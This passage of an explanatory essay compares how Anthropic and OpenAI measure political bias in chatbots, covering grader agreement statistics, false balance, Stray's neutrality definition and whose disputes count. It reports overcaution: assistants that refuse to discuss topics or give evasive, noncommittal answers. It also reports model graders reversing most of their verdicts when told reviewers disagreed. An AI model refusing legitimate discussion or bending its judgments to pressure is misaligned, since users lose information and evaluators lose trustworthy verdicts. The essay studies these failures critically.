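Hedging and even-handedness are different. Grok 4 and Llama 4 included opposing views about equally often, but Llama 4 was much less even-handed. A model can pass the main measure by writing two equally strong one-sided essays or two equally cautious ones.

The comparison between companies is less certain because Anthropic tested the Claude models with standing instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. The company acknowledges that these instructions can make an appreciable difference.

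OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five versions for each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason.

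OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for a single side, so a persuasive essay without caveats is acceptable if the user requested one. The same essay would lower the model's score on Anthropic's second measure, which Anthropic treats as secondary.

OpenAI's older models scored at most 0.138 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as good examples did not score 0. Bias was greatest on charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use show signs of political bias. That estimate covers answers on every subject, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If only 1% of answers concerned politics, up to 1% of those could show such signs.

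### How reliable the graders are

In both tests, a model helps grade its own developer's products, so it matters whether other graders agree. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time.

These percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time, so 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.56. Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' overall scores for the models. If that correlation was calculated from six models, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.98.

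The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Such evasion is the most important kind to detect when testing for hedging.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested GPT-5 and eight newer models as graders on several tasks, including Anthropic's paired prompts. When the researchers repeated a request or changed it in trivial ways, the graders changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on average across all tasks. But when told repeatedly that three independent reviewers disagreed, the graders reversed 54% of their yes/no verdicts on hedging and 69% of those on refusals.

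In an automatic test, a grader normally gives one verdict and no one challenges it, so the first result matters more for the published scores. The researchers had also chosen borderline cases, with only 50 pairs for each of the two political measures. Still, a verdict that changes so easily is weak evidence that an answer was evasive.

The study also found that the more evenly the nine graders had split before any pressure, the more likely they were to change their verdicts later. A developer could therefore have several models grade each answer and send human reviewers the answers on which the models split. Unlike an assistant in conversation, a developer running a test has time to ask a reviewer.

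Models could agree with each other often and still give unfair verdicts. People with different politics may disagree about whether an answer is balanced, and some of the 15% disagreement among human graders may reflect this. A more consistent grader may just be applying the same view of fairness every time.

### False balance

An answer that gives two sides equal space can mislead when the evidence favors one of them. Under Wikipedia's principle, which guards against this, editors should represent views "fairly, proportionately" and from reliable sources. Chang and colleagues adopted the principle but always gave their model the same number of arguments for each side. An equal split is reasonable for many disputes over values, but it would make a disproved theory look as well supported as the truth.

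Anthropic's main measure has a similar weakness. It rewards a model for supporting both sides with equally strong evidence, which an accurate model can't do if the evidence is lopsided. Anthropic requires factual accuracy, but none of the three measures tests it. OpenAI's rubric avoids part of the problem by requiring balance only among "legitimate" viewpoints, though the grader has to decide which ones qualify.

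Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes asking people on each side of a controversial topic whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. As many people as possible on each side should say that it does, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. If 90% of one side and 30% of the other approve of one answer, while 65% of each side approve of a second, the second fits Stray's definition better.

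This measures disagreement about the answer, which can be much lower than disagreement about the question. People who disagree about euthanasia might all accept the same summary of the debate. A disagreement score for the question doesn't show whether such an answer exists.

Stray asks whether people find their perspective fairly included, which doesn't require endorsing it. On a settled question, an assistant can accurately describe why people suspect a conspiracy and then explain why they are wrong. Whether believers would accept that as fair is an empirical question. If they wouldn't, the definition could favor a vague answer they approve of over a correct one, and accuracy should come first. Stray warns that accuracy alone isn't enough, since someone can deceive people using only true facts.

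### Evasiveness

An assistant that lists views and never commits to one may also frustrate users. Sun and colleagues suggest that some people would welcome opposing views, while others want a simple answer that confirms what they already believe. They did not test this on users, and the two companies' bias tests, which rely on automatic graders, did not either.

Assistants have a reason to withhold their opinions on questions of value. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated language models affected users' judgments, and a popular assistant could affect millions of people at once. An assistant can still be useful without giving its own opinion. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, so users can ask for a one-sided argument instead of a balanced summary.

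This reason doesn't justify refusing to discuss a topic. Sun and colleagues note that a refusal may be better for the developer than a biased answer, but it leaves users without information on questions that matter to them. Chang and colleagues make a similar criticism of stock refusals. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier Model Spec went further and called refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda".

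### Whose disagreement counts

A question that divides one country may be uncontroversial in another, just as a disagreement score depends on who the annotators are. Both companies' tests focus on US politics. OpenAI reports early signs that the same five kinds of bias occur in other regions, but this doesn't show that the same topics divide people there.

Models that predict controversy also perform worse on groups they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a model to recognize divisive answers on a general Reddit forum, where it reached an F1 score of 74.8. The score fell to 70.0 on a forum aimed at men and 66.5 on one aimed at women.

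Both companies partly answer this objection by letting others change the defaults. OpenAI lets developers and users override many of its rules, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. But most consumer chatbot users probably keep the defaults, so the companies' choice of which disputes to treat as open still matters.

Developers could make that choice with help from the people affected. Before releasing a model, developers could predict which questions will divide users in each country and ask a panel from the opposing sides to judge sample answers. The panel could separate disputes over values from disputes over evidence, and experts could identify the questions that the evidence has settled.
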